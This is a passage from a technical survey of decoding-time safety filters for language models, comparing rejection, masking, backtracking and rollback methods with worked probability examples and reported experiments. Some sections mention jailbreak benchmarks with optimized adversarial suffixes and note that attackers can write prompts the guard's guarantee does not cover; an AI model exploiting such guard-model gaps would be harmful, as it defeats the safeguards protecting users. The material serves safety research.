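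ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) adds the score instead of multiplying by its exponential. The version that Einbinder and colleagues tested takes the K most probable tokens, adds w times each one's value to its probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose one token has probability 0.6 and value 0.5, and another has probability 0.1 and value 0.8. At w = 1, the totals are 1.1 and 0.9, so the first wins. At w = 2, they are 1.6 and 1.7, so the second wins. As w grows, the probabilities stop mattering and ARGS in effect applies the least-bad rule at every step, picking the candidate with the highest value even where the model's own choice was fine.

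A soft filter can still get stuck in practice, as in the CARDS method. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the model drafts a short segment, and the method compares the segment's score r with a target τ. A segment that reaches the target always passes, and one that falls short passes with probability exp((r − τ)/β). With β = 0.1, a segment that is 0.2 short passes about one time in seven, and one that is 0.5 short about one time in 148. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes a hard threshold. The published algorithm redraws until a segment passes, with no limit on the number of attempts. In the paper's tests with LLaMA 7B, CARDS averaged 833 model calls per 128-token answer, or about 6.5 per token kept.

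Soft steering did little against deliberately harmful requests in the same study. On the AdvBench set, the share of successful attacks on Mistral 7B was 71% without steering, 67% with ARGS and 63% with CARDS. The score came from a general model of human preferences, and a model trained specifically for safety might have done better.

Einbinder and colleagues compared the methods using their own value estimator for all of them. In a direct comparison with controlled decoding, value-filtered decoding gave more harmless answers on all three datasets:

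| Dataset | Unfiltered | Controlled decoding | Value-filtered decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because it used controlled decoding at a strength of 0.2, the weakest of the five that Einbinder and colleagues tried. They chose settings that imposed a similar estimated constraint on both methods. At a strength of 0.2, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities can change by at most 22%.

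In the results across all settings, value-filtered decoding kept answers closer in meaning to the unfiltered model's than controlled decoding, ARGS or CARDS did at the same level of harmlessness. Its balance of helpfulness and harmlessness was similar to theirs or somewhat better, with no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF, it left 83% of answers unchanged at α = 0.05, 44% at α = 0.45 and 13% at α = 0.85, while the other methods changed every answer. Part of this gap probably arises because value-filtered decoding keeps the model's first draw if it passes, whereas controlled decoding draws again at random from a reweighted pool, which would change the wording even if the reweighting were negligible.

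The two kinds of filter also respond differently to errors in the estimated values. An error in a soft filter's score changes the probabilities at every step. With a strength of 10 and errors of up to 0.05, the total probability of a group of tokens could be off by as much as 24 percentage points. An error affects a hard filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, but near the threshold even a small error can create a dead end. In 15 comparisons by Einbinder and colleagues, some with random noise added to the estimates, value-filtered decoding gave more harmless answers than controlled decoding in 14.

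Both kinds of filter can only choose among the model's candidate tokens. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats this as a basic limit of sampling methods. It proposes inserting a few extra tokens, chosen using the reward model's gradients, to steer the text in a better direction.

### When a single token does the harm

Accepting the least bad token is reasonable if it narrowly misses the threshold and later text can make up for it. A customer-service reply that starts out curt can still end politely. But some tokens, such as a slur or the name of an anonymous witness, do their full harm as soon as they appear. The judge in Einbinder and colleagues' experiments, for example, labels an answer unsafe if it contains a single slur, even one that the answer partly masks or quotes only to condemn.

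Random draws with repeats make this worse. Suppose the model is about to write the witness's name and gives that token a probability of 0.99, with harmless alternatives making up the remaining 1%. The filter correctly rejects the name, but 67% of the time all 40 draws will be the name, and the fallback then writes it even though the prefix was recoverable. Searching the tokens in order of probability, as in CBF-LLM, would have found a harmless alternative on the second try.

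The algorithm also accepts the best candidate no matter how far it falls short. With c at 0.8, it accepts a token with an estimated value of 0.02 just as it would one with an estimated value of 0.79. It has already computed the estimate, so adding a second, lower limit for the fallback would take one extra comparison. If the best candidate fell below that limit, the system would have to stop or go back.

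## Does backtracking give the text the model would have written if it were safe?

A system that deletes text and tries again will usually find something the filter accepts, but the method of retrying affects which acceptable texts it produces and how often. Some methods preserve the model's relative probabilities among acceptable texts, while others favor texts the model would rarely have written.

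### The target distribution

The target distribution is the model's distribution over complete texts, with the probabilities of unacceptable texts set to zero and the remaining probabilities divided by their sum. If the unfiltered model is twice as likely to write one acceptable text as another, the same is true under the target. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) points out that, of all distributions that never produce an unacceptable text, the target is the closest to the model's own by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

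Miyaoka and Inoue's proof about rescaling covers only a single step. Choosing the closest distribution at every step does not produce the closest distribution over whole texts, because an ordinary filter rescales the next token's probabilities at every step, while the target rescales the probabilities of whole texts once.

### Three procedures on the nine strings

In the nine-string example, the four acceptable texts (BA, CA, CB and CC) are equally likely, so the target gives each of them 1/4.

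Suppose the system starts over whenever the filter rejects a symbol. Each attempt produces each good string with probability 1/9 and fails with probability 5/9. A failed attempt has no effect on the next one, so the system outputs each of the four good strings with probability exactly 1/4. It takes 9/4, or 2.25, attempts on average.

Ordinary filters use masking, which sets the probability of rejected continuations to zero and rescales the rest. Masking gets stuck whenever A comes first, which happens one time in three. If the system can also go back one step at a dead end, it deletes A, bars it, and chooses between B and C. It then always finishes, but half of its texts are BA, the only acceptable text that starts with B.

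| Procedure | BA | CA | CB | CC | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | – |
| Restart after any rejection | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Masking | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Masking, one step back at a dead end | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

The distortion arises because B has one acceptable ending and C has three. Masking doesn't account for this difference at the first symbol, and after B it moves all the probability of BB and BC to BA. Going back further doesn't fix this, since BA still gets 1/2 if the system masks symbols and restarts from the beginning only at dead ends. Restarting is exact only if the system restarts after every rejected draw, even when another symbol would have passed.

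### How large the distortion can be

In real text the distortion can be much worse than a factor of two. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code completion. A programmer wants the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a software library. The model gives the highest probability, 57.44%, to `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version. The correct function, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is second with 19.21%. Masking raises the probability of `matrix_power`, which does something else, from 0.20% to 57.70%, making it the most likely output.

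This happens because the filter accepts "matrix", which is the beginning of several valid names. The model then gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the filter rejects it, and most of the remaining probability goes to "power". The resulting code is valid, but the model gave it a very low probability.

Even a perfect process verifier wouldn't prevent this distortion if it only accepted or rejected prefixes. On the nine strings, it would reject A immediately but accept both B and C, so BA would again get 1/2. To match the target, the system must weight each token's probability by the value of the prefix it leads to. B then gets 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9 and C gets 1/3 · 1 = 1/3, which rescale to the correct 1/4 and 3/4. But *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that nobody can compute these values exactly in practice, because that requires summing over every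 possible continuation.

Kim and colleagues prove that no fast token-by-token model can match the target for every model and every filter unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Their proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that checks the solution. A token-by-token model that matched the target would write only puzzles that have solutions, so we could use its probabilities to tell quickly whether a given puzzle has one. No fast algorithm can do that for every puzzle unless P = NP.

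### Why restarting becomes too expensive

Restarting avoids the distortion, but its cost can grow exponentially with length. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, consider a model that makes an unacceptable choice with probability p at each token. A text of d tokens is then acceptable with probability (1 − p)^d, so the system needs on average

1 / (1 − p)^d

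attempts. At p = 1%, this is about 7.5 attempts for 200 tokens and about 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. Stopping each attempt at the first rejection saves some work, but the longer text still requires about 2.3 million generated tokens.

Restarting takes far fewer attempts in ordinary chat. In Einbinder and colleagues' tests, between 76% and 86% of the unfiltered answers were harmless. If every prompt had a rate in that range, the system would need fewer than 1.4 attempts on average. Restarting becomes impractical on the prompts where a filter matters most, because the model rarely produces an acceptable answer to them. If one answer in a thousand is acceptable, the system needs a thousand attempts on average.

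One remedy is to keep track of rejected texts. ASAp, an earlier method that Melcer and colleagues use for comparison, subtracts the probability of each rejected text so that the model can't produce it again. The acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities, so the method stays exact. On the nine strings, it reduces the average number of attempts from 2.25 to 2.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, CARS, that records each failure and also every other token that the filter would have rejected along the way. If the model draws AA, CARS rules out AB and AC as well, so the model never starts with A again. The average falls to about 1.76 attempts. In tests that generated varied inputs for finding software bugs, a method that recorded only the failures sometimes still had a rejection rate above 99% after 1,000 samples. CARS lowered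 the rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples.

That is a large saving for anyone who wants many texts from the same prompt. A chat system usually needs only one answer to each prompt, so it would start with an empty record every time. CARS also needs a filter that can check the whole vocabulary quickly at each prefix, which a grammar checker can do but a neural safety classifier generally can't.

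### Keeping part of a rejected text

Approximately Aligned Decoding (AprAD) discards more text than masking, which removes only the rejected token, but less than restarting, which removes everything. Melcer and colleagues borrowed its rule for how much to discard from speculative sampling, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens and a large model check them.

Speculative sampling checks a small model's draft against a large model, from left to right. If the small model gave a token probability s and the large model gives it probability q, it keeps the token with probability q/s, or always if q is larger than s. When it rejects a token, it also discards the rest of the draft. It then draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does, in proportion to the difference. The resulting text follows the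 large model's distribution exactly.

AprAD uses the same language model in both roles. The "small model" is the model's distribution before a rejection, and the "large model" is that distribution with the rejected text removed. Suppose the system draws BB, which the filter rejects. Before the rejection, three of the nine possible strings started with B. Afterwards, two of eight do. AprAD therefore keeps the B with probability

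(2/8) / (3/9) = 3/4.

If AprAD keeps the B, it draws a new second symbol. Otherwise it deletes the B too and starts again with A or C. In a long text, removing one rejected ending barely changes the probabilities of the early tokens, so AprAD usually keeps most of the text.

The method is approximate because it applies the test only to rejected texts, and speculative sampling gives the right distribution only if every draft goes through the test. If the first attempt produces BA, the user gets it without the test, even though the filter would have rejected its neighbors BB and BC. Over all branches of the nine-string example, BA has probability 23/60, or about 0.38, and each C string has about 0.21, roughly halfway between the target and masking.

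Melcer and colleagues ran a similar test with the 27 possible three-letter strings. They drew 10,000 samples with each method and measured the divergence from the target. Their version of masking steps back at dead ends. The figures in brackets are model calls per output token.

| Rejected strings | ASAp | Masking | AprAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA and AAC | 0.001 (1.04) | 0.043 (1.00) | 0.016 (1.01) |
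| All that start with A, except AAC | 0.001 (1.23) | 0.384 (1.11) | 0.154 (1.21) |
| All except AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA | 0.000 (3.64) | 0.177 (1.67) | 0.052 (2.14) |

AprAD removes more than half of the distortion in each row, but in the middle row it takes almost as much computation as ASAp, which is exact. The approximation is worthwhile only when acceptable texts are rare, as in the last row.

The advantage is clearer in longer texts. The researchers asked Mistral 7B to write up to 200 tokens without using a given vowel, for 25 combinations of task and vowel. They stopped each attempt after 2,000 model calls. Four AI researchers rated the quality of the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced each one.

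| Method | Quality | Model calls per token |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 1.00 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 4.20 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 321 |

Masking often satisfied the rule by misspelling words, as in "computionl modeles", or by replacing the forbidden letter with a Cyrillic lookalike. AprAD mostly used different words instead. ASAp scored low mainly because of the limit on model calls, which cut many of its texts off after a word or two. The scores are rough, with only 25 texts per method, but the gap between masking and AprAD fits the theory.

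The choice of method matters less when violations are rare. On programming tasks where the filter blocked calls to nonexistent functions, AprAD and ASAp both solved 31.6% of tasks on the first attempt with a 15-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.8% for masking and 30.6% without a filter. AprAD made only 1.6% more model calls than there were tokens in its output.

AdapTrack, the method of Li and colleagues, corrects earlier, without waiting for the model to draw an invalid token. At each new prefix, it runs the filter on all possible next tokens and adds up the probability of the invalid ones. In the PyTorch example, ruling out `matrix_rank` reduces the correct probability of starting with "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise switches to another beginning. On the nine strings, this rule gives each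 acceptable text a probability of exactly 1/4.

On a dataset of 419 renamed library functions, designed to provoke the problem, AdapTrack raised one code model's share of correct completions from 10.98% with masking to 50.60%. On 1,000 examples from real programs, another model improved from 35.60% to 49.30%. Like CARS, AdapTrack is limited in practice because it has to run the filter on many tokens that the model may never draw. With a slower filter, Li and colleagues could check only the most probable tokens and had to treat the rest as invalid.

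### What a process verifier adds

Sometimes any acceptable text will do. A programmer who needs a correct proof or a working function may not care whether it is the one the model would most probably have written. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this easier task, in which a system has to produce one acceptable text to which the model gives a nonzero probability. The system can query the model for a next token after any prefix, and it can use a process verifier to check whether a prefix still has an acceptable completion. The paper measures efficiency by the expected number of calls to the model.

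In the simplest example, a model writes D random binary digits, and the only acceptable text is all zeros. If the system can check only finished texts, it needs 2^D attempts on average, each taking D model calls. With a process verifier, it can reject each wrong digit immediately, so it needs an average of two calls per digit. For D = 20, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

A verifier can also make up for a lack of computing power. Suppose each digit determines whether to include a particular number from a list, and a text is acceptable if the chosen numbers add up to a given total. This is a version of the knapsack problem. Checking a finished answer is easy, but finding one is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. With a perfect process verifier, the system can try both digits at each position and keep one that the verifier accepts, but the verifier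 then has to solve the hard problem itself.

A verifier also does not help if the obstacle lies in the model. In another of their constructions, an acceptable text has an even number of ones, but the model always adds a last digit that makes that number odd, except after one secret string. The verifier accepts every unfinished text because each could still end acceptably. After any string but the secret one, the model gives the only acceptable last digit a probability of zero, so the system reaches a dead end. Any method needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average to find the secret string.

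Backtracking is especially useful when each step can ruin the text. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) describes a path of n steps, each with a 50% chance of reaching a dead end. A system that can only restart needs on the order of 2^n attempts, while one that can undo a bad step needs 2n steps on average. The paper proves that if the system knows the exact expected number of steps needed to finish from every state, the fastest strategy never undoes more than the latest step. Small errors in those numbers can make any efficient search fail if they occur in the worst possible places, so the proof doesn't show what a system with a learned verifier should do.

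Botta and colleagues test a sampler that, when the verifier rejects the text, deletes the last B tokens, replaces them with the most probable tokens, and then resumes random sampling. It can do this at most Q times, after which it no longer uses the verifier.

One test used a small model trained to write balanced brackets, such as "[()]". On prefixes where the model tended to make mistakes, it completed only 33.1% correctly on its own, compared with 92.1% with a simple trained verifier, Q = 4 and B = 6. But the verifier had been trained on many of those same mistakes. On 10,000 new prompts with Q = 4 and B = 4, backtracking reduced errors from 240 to 179, or from 462 to 200 when the model sampled from its full distribution.

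In a more realistic experiment, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code model, wrote test cases for a Python function. The score was the share of requested test cases that were correct and different from the others.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No backtracking | 0.660 ± 0.042 |
| Random verifier, Q = 4, B = 4 | 0.663 ± 0.027 |
| Trained verifier, Q = 4, B = 4 | 0.714 ± 0.011 |
| Perfect verifier, Q = 4, B = 4 | 0.719 ± 0.022 |
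| Trained verifier, Q = 10, B = 4 | 0.692 ± 0.025 |
| Trained verifier, Q = 4, B = 10 | 0.622 ± 0.046 |

Backtracking at random moments didn't help, so any benefit came from the verifier's judgment. The improvement from 0.660 to 0.714 is only a little more than one standard error, but the gains were larger at settings where the model sampled more randomly. A perfect verifier was hardly better than the trained one. Erasing more text seems to have hurt, perhaps because the model could make a new mistake with every token it regenerated.

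### Backtracking at random

A learned verifier's small errors can build up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) illustrates this with a model that draws the letters a, b and c at random, where a text is acceptable if it contains no c. In the target distribution, a and b are equally common. Suppose the verifier overestimates the value of every prefix that ends in a by 10%. A system that weights each token by its estimated value will then write a 52.4% of the time. In a text of 10,000 letters, that makes about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, a difference of 240, when chance alone would rarely shift the number by more than 100. The distribution of the system's texts therefore barely overlaps with the target, even though every text is acceptable.

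Their remedy, called VGB, is to let the system go back at random even when nothing has gone wrong. Let v(x) be the estimated value of prefix x, and p(t) the model's probability for token t. At each step, the system stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it chooses among these moves in proportion to their weights:

- delete the last token, with weight v(x)
- add token t, with weight p(t) · v(x plus t).

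The algorithm can only add a token when the prefix is empty, and can only delete one when the text is finished. At a dead end, every possible next token has weight zero, so it can only delete a token.

The errors cancel because the same estimate, v, controls movement in both directions. If v is too high for some prefix, the system enters that prefix too often but also backs out of it too often. In the long run, the system moves from x to x plus t as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to P(x plus t) · v(x plus t), where P is the probability that the unfiltered model writes that prefix. For a finished text, v is 1 if the text is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The time the system spends at each acceptable text is therefore proportional to the model's probability of writing it, which is the target.

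This requires many extra steps. With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to v(x), which is also the weight for deleting one, so the system is as likely to go back as forward. A random walk of this kind takes about H² steps to cover a distance of H.

The main guarantee depends on two assumptions. At every prefix, the estimate must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, above or below, and the check on finished texts must be exact. After a number of steps proportional to

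H² · (1 + ε)⁴,

apart from logarithmic factors, the system is at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Those finished texts follow the target as closely as the developer wishes, in exchange for a modest number of extra steps. If the text isn't finished, the system runs again, so the total is about H³ steps. For 200 tokens, H³ is 8 million. Rohatgi and colleagues say that a small change reduces the total to about H², or 40,000 in this case, which is still far more than the 200 steps of ordinary generation.

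The assumption about the estimates requires an estimate of exactly zero for every unrecoverable prefix, because its true value is zero. A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, but a small positive estimate would only slow the walk down, since the long-run shares don't depend on it. An estimate of zero for a recoverable prefix is worse, because the system can then never produce any text that starts with it.

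The other assumption is a problem for safety because no exact test of harmfulness exists. A developer could define "acceptable" as "accepted by the guard model", but the guarantee would then count any harmful text the guard model misses as acceptable. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs no exact final check and allows larger errors at some prefixes, as long as the average error is small. After about H⁵ steps, the probability the system gives to most texts typical of the target is below the correct one by at most a limited factor, but that factor can be in the tens of thousands at 200 tokens. The result also doesn't limit how often the system produces unacceptable text.

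The paper's experiments used a faster version that stops at the first finished text, which can bias the results. In the nine-string example, if a poor verifier gives A, B and C the same value of 1/2, the full walk still gives BA its correct share of 1/4. The version that stops early gives it 3/8, which is still closer than the 1/2 it gets from masking.

The shortcut also did fairly well on real models. When Qwen 2.5, a small open model, wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with token-by-token sampling. Both methods were about equally accurate on the range of object types. In another test, the model wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e", and VGB's sentences were more coherent according to GPT-4o-mini, another language model. That test didn't require a trained verifier because the estimate used a fixed chance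 of error for each remaining token.

Later work has extended the walk to other kinds of models. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to language models that fill in masked tokens. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies it to image generation, where verifier errors can again slow the walk without changing the target. Methods without this protection remain vulnerable to a bad verifier. In an example from *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a model answered a question correctly by majority vote over ordinary samples, but incorrectly when a misaligned verifier guided the sampling.

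Particle filtering reduces the waiting time by working on many drafts at once. After each token, the system drops weak drafts and copies strong ones, according to their estimated values. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that with N drafts the distance from the target is at most proportional to H/√N. This requires that the estimates are accurate on average and that no single token raises the true value by more than a fixed factor. The drafts can run in parallel, so the waiting time grows with H rather than H². But a text twice as long needs four times as many drafts to keep the same bound.

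Matching the target closely doesn't always improve the answers. On most of the mathematics problems that Golowich and colleagues tried, particle filtering with 32 drafts beat choosing the best of 32 independent answers. But more accurate value estimates did not lead to more correct answers, and often led to fewer. The target preserves the model's preferences among acceptable texts, which may not be the best guide to quality.

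### Rejecting whole outputs

Kim and colleagues return to restarting and reduce the computation it takes by changing the model. Their method, GUARD, trains a copy of the model to imitate the target, then generates complete texts from the copy until one passes the filter. Because the filter checks only finished texts, generation never reaches a dead end.

Training the copy introduces some distortion, and a simple identity shows how this relates to the cost. The divergence of the copy from the target is equal to

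(divergence of the accepted texts from the target) − log(acceptance rate).

For the unfiltered model on the nine strings, the accepted texts match the target exactly and the acceptance rate is 4/9, so the divergence is −log(4/9), or 0.81. If training produced a copy that wrote BA half the time and each C string one time in six, it would never fail the check, so the second term would be zero, but the accepted texts would diverge from the target by 0.13. Both terms are at least zero, so bringing the copy closer to the target limits both the distortion and the number of retries.

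In one test, a text of 30 tokens had to contain the word "amazing". The original model, Gemma 2B, did so about once in 435 attempts, and the trained copy about once in 2.4 attempts. In another test, GPT-2 had to end a story that opened gloomily with a very positive sentence, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%. Asking Gemma to include "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, but the word then appeared mostly near the beginning and the texts were less varied. GUARD's texts were almost as varied as the target's.

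Training used 800,000 sample texts for the first task and 1.5 million for the second. Changing the rules would mean training again, which an ordinary filter doesn't require. The system also can't show the user any text until a complete answer has passed. Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD against attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, but they tested it only on the word and story tasks.

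## How far back should the system go?

Restarting deletes the whole draft, while masking deletes only the rejected token. A system that rolls back to a point in between needs a rule for choosing that point.

The value function makes it possible to compare the choices. If the system returns to prefix x and lets the model write again, the chance of a safe ending is V(x), so it needs 1/V(x) attempts on average. If each attempt runs for about k tokens before a guard model rejects it, the total cost is roughly

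k / V(x)

tokens. Going back further increases k, but it usually increases V(x) as well, since the value tends to fall along a text that ends badly.

Suppose a guard model flags an answer at token 60. If the answer's value (the chance that a continuation from that point passes) was 0.9 until a slip in the last few words, going back 5 tokens means generating about 6 tokens on average to get an answer that passes, and starting over means generating about 67. But if the model agreed to a harmful request in its opening words, the value might have been 0.5 before the first token and only 0.03 by token 20. Going back 40 tokens then takes about 1,300 tokens, because nearly every retry fails in the same way, while starting over takes 120.

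### A fixed window of tokens

The simplest rule is to always delete the same number of tokens. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines this rule with a short delay before the user sees the text.

1. Keep the newest b tokens in a hidden buffer and show the user only the older ones.
2. After every b/2 new tokens, have a guard model check the whole answer so far, including the buffer.
3. If the guard model finds the answer unsafe, delete the b tokens in the buffer.
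4. Write b new tokens, usually with some change of method, and check again.
5. Give up after N attempts.

The check interval limits how late the guard model can detect harm. If it needs d harmful tokens to detect harm, the next check may come up to b/2 tokens later, so deleting b tokens is certain to remove all the harm only if d is at most b/2. With a buffer of 40 tokens, the guard model has to detect the harm within 20 tokens. The user can already see anything older than the buffer.

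When the N attempts run out, CARE continues generating, so text the guard model has just rejected can reach the user. Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version could return a fixed refusal at this point.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from BeaverTails, with a buffer of 40 tokens and at most five interventions. In a pilot run without intervention, 12.28% of its answers were harmful. The quality score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the model's answer to its own. The last column gives the average number of tokens a user had to wait for, including the initial 40.

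| Change after the rollback | Harmful answers | Quality | Tokens of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain resampling) | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Fixed apology as an opening | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Self-criticism | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58.26 |
| Self-criticism that opens with the apology | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |
| ARGS, strength 10 | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Contrastive decoding, strength 1 | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |

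To produce the self-criticism, the system shows the model its draft and asks it to reflect briefly on what was wrong. The reply goes into the empty buffer, and the model continues from there. The user therefore sees an answer that breaks off with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". Contrastive decoding subtracts the scores of a deliberately unsafe model from the model's own, which makes tokens the unsafe model favors less likely.

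The same classifier was both the guard model and the judge of the finished answers. The harmful answers in the table are therefore those that the system detected but failed to repair, or that the classifier detected only in the finished text. The table doesn't include harm that the classifier can't detect.

### Why the retry has to differ

Plain resampling repaired only 18% of the harmful answers, even with five attempts. A variant of CARE uses less computation by going back only once and then no longer checking. With plain resampling, it left 10.72% of answers harmful, so the first retry repaired about 13% of the harmful ones. If each retry independently had that chance, five would have repaired about half. The lower actual figure suggests that a few answers had a good chance of being repaired while most had almost none.

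This is what the value function predicts. The model draws the retry from the same prefix with the same narrow settings, which allowed only the 20 most probable tokens. If the user is still asking for something harmful and the visible text has already begun to supply it, the model will probably continue. Even the fixed apology, which requires no reflection, produced about 70% of the improvement that the full self-criticism did. The apology changes the prefix so that a refusal is a natural way to continue.

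A little more randomness also helped. Raising the temperature makes improbable tokens more likely, and self-criticism worked best at a temperature of 1.1, compared with the model's default of 0.7. Above that, the results got worse.

Each of these changes lowers quality, but much less when the system applies it only after a rollback. Contrastive decoding at full strength on every token lowered the quality score to 0.01 and still left 6.55% of answers harmful. With rollback, most safe answers stay as the model wrote them.

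The one-rollback variant uses the changed method for the rest of the answer. With contrastive decoding at full strength, it left 3.54% of answers harmful, compared with 4.57% for the full system, and cut the average wait from 58 tokens to 40, but quality fell from 49.63 to 45.41. The full system probably left more harmful answers because it returns to normal generation after each repaired buffer, where the model can drift back to harmful text. Continuous intervention prevents this only if it is strong enough to work without further checks. At a strength of 0.75, the variant left 9.57% of answers harmful, compared with 7.32% for the full system.

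### More distance or more attempts

Hu and colleagues also compared two ways to use extra waiting time, both with self-criticism. With a 20-token buffer, they raised the number of retries from 1 to 28, and the share of harmful answers leveled off near 4.5%. With a single retry, they raised the buffer from 20 tokens to 60, and the share fell to about 1% at 120 tokens of waiting. That wait equals the time to fill a 60-token buffer twice, so it seems to describe retried answers rather than the average answer. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

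One retry from further back therefore did better than 28 from nearby. Harmful answers often go wrong in their opening words, and with a 60-token buffer, the system restarts the answer completely if it finds a problem in the first 60 tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of going further back, though, because a larger buffer also allows a longer self-criticism. CARE cuts off any criticism longer than the buffer, so a 20-token buffer may hold little more than the apology.

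Botta and colleagues found the opposite with Python test cases, where deleting ten tokens did worse than deleting four. The results probably differ because a wrong value in a test case is a local mistake, while an answer that has agreed to a harmful request went wrong much earlier.

### The last complete claim

A system that goes back a fixed number of tokens can stop in the middle of a word or an argument. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) instead returns to the end of the last complete claim, which is usually a sentence or a line. It marks a boundary when a period, a newline or another closing token becomes probable enough and the current claim has reached a minimum length.

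At each boundary, a guard model scores the text for categories such as violence, hate and "safe". The system rejects the newest claim unless the safe score exceeds the highest unsafe score by more than a chosen margin. A margin of 1, which Kang and colleagues describe as strict enforcement, would reject every claim under the rule as written, because the scores lie between 0 and 1 and so can't differ by more than 1.

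After a rejection, the system deletes the claim and writes another. It counts all its steps, and if the count exceeds the length of the text by too much, it begins to disturb the model's cached state, the stored record of earlier tokens that saves the model from processing them again at every step. The system can add random noise to this cache, or mask or shuffle parts of it, so that the next attempt starts from a slightly different state. The published algorithm never resets the count, so once the disturbance starts, it continues for the rest of the answer.

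The disturbance matters because the system never goes back past an accepted claim. Suppose the guard model accepts "Here are the steps:" because it contains nothing harmful. If every likely continuation is harmful, the system returns to the end of that claim after each rejection. If it could delete the accepted claim along with the rejected one, it could try a different lead-in and escape the dead end.

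### Testing the theorem

Kang and colleagues state a theorem that their procedure, without the disturbance, reproduces the target distribution, which is the model's own distribution restricted to acceptable texts. The theorem assumes that at least one acceptable text exists and that when the guard model rejects a prefix, it also rejects every text beginning with that prefix. If each symbol counts as a claim, the nine-string example meets both conditions, but the theorem fails there.

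With a perfect guard model, redrawing each rejected symbol has the same effect as masking with a perfect process verifier, so half of the texts are BA, compared with a quarter in the target distribution. With the original filter, the system starts with A a third of the time, and in those cases it never finishes.

The mistake in the proof is in a sum over the number of retries. Let v be the probability that the model's next claim is a particular acceptable one, and u the probability that the guard model rejects the next claim. The system can arrive at the acceptable claim on the first attempt, after one rejection, after two, and so on. The total probability is

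v + u · v + u² · v + … = v / (1 − u).

The published proof multiplies every term by an extra factor of 1 − u, which makes the sum equal to v. For A after B, v is 1/3 and u is 2/3, so the published sum is 1/3. The correct sum is 1, as it must be if the system keeps drawing until it gets an A. The proof then divides the product over all claims by the total probability of acceptable texts. That division would produce the target, but the algorithm never performs it.

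The corrected formula gives each text a probability equal to

(the model's probability for the text) / (the product of the pass rates at each claim),

where a pass rate is the chance that a newly written claim is accepted. This matches the target only if the product is the same for every acceptable text. For BA it is 2/3 · 1/3 = 2/9, and for the three C strings it is 2/3 · 1 = 2/3. Texts with a risky opening have low pass rates later on, so the system produces them too often. The theorem would be true if the system returned to the very beginning after each rejection, but it would then have the cost of restarting.

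A separate guarantee by Kang and colleagues doesn't depend on this theorem. They run the system on a set of test prompts, average the risk scores that the guard model gives the answers, and calculate an upper limit for the average risk on new prompts. For example, if 500 test answers all had a risk score of zero, the limit would be about 0.6% at 95% confidence. The limit holds only if the new prompts resemble the test prompts, and an attacker can easily write prompts that don't. It also applies only to the guard model's score, which may differ from actual harm.

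In the experiments, Llama 3.1 models answered harmful requests from two collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Each request ended in a string of characters optimized to keep the model from refusing. The claim-based method had the lowest average risk of the six methods tested. It took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 when it stored the guard model's intermediate results. Generating ten answers and choosing the safest took over 40 seconds and had a higher risk.

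These results support checking an answer while the model writes it, but they don't show that claim boundaries are good rollback points. The experiments don't compare claim boundaries with a fixed window. They also measure only risk and speed, so disturbing the cached state could have damaged the text without affecting the scores.

### Where the risk built up

Developers can train a model to choose the rollback point itself, or have a separate program look for it while the model runs. *RBCBF*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, treats a violation at the end of a text as the result of risk accumulated along the prefix. It selects the rollback point from the prefixes that contributed most to the violation. It then changes the next-token probabilities under several safety rules, so the retry differs from the first attempt.

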